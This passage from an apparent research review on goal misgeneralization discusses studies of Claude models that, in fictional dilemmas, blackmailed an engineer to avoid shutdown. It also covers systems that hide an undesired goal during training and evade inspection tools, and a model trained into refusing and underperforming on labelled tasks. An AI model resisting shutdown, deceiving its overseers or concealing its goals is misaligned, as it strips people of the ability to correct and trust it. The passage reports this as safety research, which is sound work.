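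Brown and Young offer a possible explanation for such leftovers, based on their agents, which looked for coloured shapes in mazes. In their model, an agent gives each feature a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises its features' values until the object's value reaches a certain level.

We can work out what happens when an agent trains first on a red cross and then on a red ring if we simplify the model so that all features are equally noticeable and the target value is 1.

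| | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on the red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After training on the red ring | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The ring gets only 0.25 because red was already worth 0.5 when the second stage began. The cross keeps its value because no maze in the second stage contained a cross. The red cross is now worth 1.25 and the red ring 1, so an agent choosing between them will tend to go for the cross, although the latest training rewarded only the ring.

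The full model lets some features matter more than others. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained on one goal, it also predicted the preferences of agents trained on two goals. With a similar model for larger systems, designers could predict that a training plan would produce a wrong goal before training the system. So far the evidence comes only from mazes, and a version of the model that ignored the order of training did almost as well.

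### Teaching reasons as well as actions

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested which kinds of training carry over to new situations in Claude, Anthropic's language model. Chris Olah co-wrote both this paper and the 2016 one. In fictional dilemmas, older Claude models had sometimes done serious harm, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers mainly blamed gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tool use. They did not show that a correct reward had produced a wrong goal, so this is not a clear case of goal misgeneralization, but the models did act competently and harmfully in conditions that their safety training had not covered.

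Training on situations close to the test worked less well than one might expect. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained a model on about 10,000 responses that resisted the temptation, but the rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the responses also included thoughtful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

In another dataset, users described their own ethical problems and the model gave them careful advice, but the model faced no dilemmas itself. Training on this dataset worked as well as training on the largest set of imitation dilemmas, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Training directly on imitations of the test lowered the measured rate without a matching improvement in the broader assessment, so it could have made a remaining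 problem harder to detect.

More varied training data also helped. The researchers added descriptions of tools to ordinary training conversations, although the model never needed the tools, and varied the instructions before each conversation. The model's behaviour in the dilemmas then improved faster during training. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AI systems that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, though none of this material was aimed at blackmail.

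*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that documents of this kind can determine what a model learns from later examples. Two models trained on the same later examples adopted different values if they had first trained on documents describing different intended values. The later examples were consistent with both sets of values.

This approach resembles Shah and colleagues' suggestion to change a system's inductive biases so that it favours the intended goal. Nothing in the 2016 section on shift closely matches it, and most of the remedies there are meant to correct, detect or tolerate bad predictions. The approach may reduce the need to foresee every situation, since a reason can apply to cases that no example covers. But Kutasov and colleagues could not rule out harmful behaviour in situations outside their tests, and they do not expect these methods to stop a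 model from exploiting faulty rewards.

### Systems that hide a wrong goal

Shah and colleagues describe a harder case in which a system hides an undesired goal during training because it knows that people may shut it down. This is similar to the deceptive alignment that worried Hubinger's group. If the system later recognizes that conditions have changed, it has no reason to report this or ask for help, except where doing so serves its goal. More varied training would only give it more situations in which to behave well. Even an adversary that searches for levels with high regret would find nothing wrong if the system could tell that every level was part of training.

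One can fairly defend asking for help as a way to shape a system during training, before it acquires such a goal. But the method does not help designers who already have a deceptive system and don't know it.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this kind of split in small language models. They first taught a model to imitate two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the opposite. They then rewarded the model for correct answers to questions labelled A. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on those questions and fell from 40 per cent to zero on questions labelled B. The questions differed only in their labels, so the model still had the ability to answer those labelled B but had learned to respond as Alice, who refuses them.

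In a version with six labels, training on three of them made the model refuse questions with the other three. Varying the training tasks did not help, because the model treated everything outside them differently. Another version labeled tasks by year. Training on 2025 tasks improved the model on those, but it still underperformed on tasks from 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 tasks did not improve it on 2027 tasks. If a company kept retraining such a system as conditions changed, it would still underperform on the next year's tasks.

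The researchers also analysed a simple mathematical model of this process. Suppose a system follows policy *i* with probability *w*ᵢ, and each policy earns an average reward *r*ᵢ in training. Each probability depends on an adjustable score ηᵢ, and a higher score makes the policy more likely. Training changes the scores at the rate

dηᵢ/dt = *w*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *R̄*)

where *R̄* is the system's average reward. Policies that earn less than the best eventually disappear. If two policies both earn the highest reward, the one that starts out more likely gains faster, for as long as worse policies keep the average down. So even when the reward can't distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, training can widen whatever lead one of them had at the start.

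These models show that such failures are possible, but not how often they would arise if nobody built them in. Shah and colleagues think the deceptive case gives designers one advantage, because the system must in some sense know that its behaviour is unwanted. Researchers might find that knowledge inside the network, or train other models to expose it, and then penalize the deception. But Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this could instead produce a system that also hides its deception from the tools used to inspect it.
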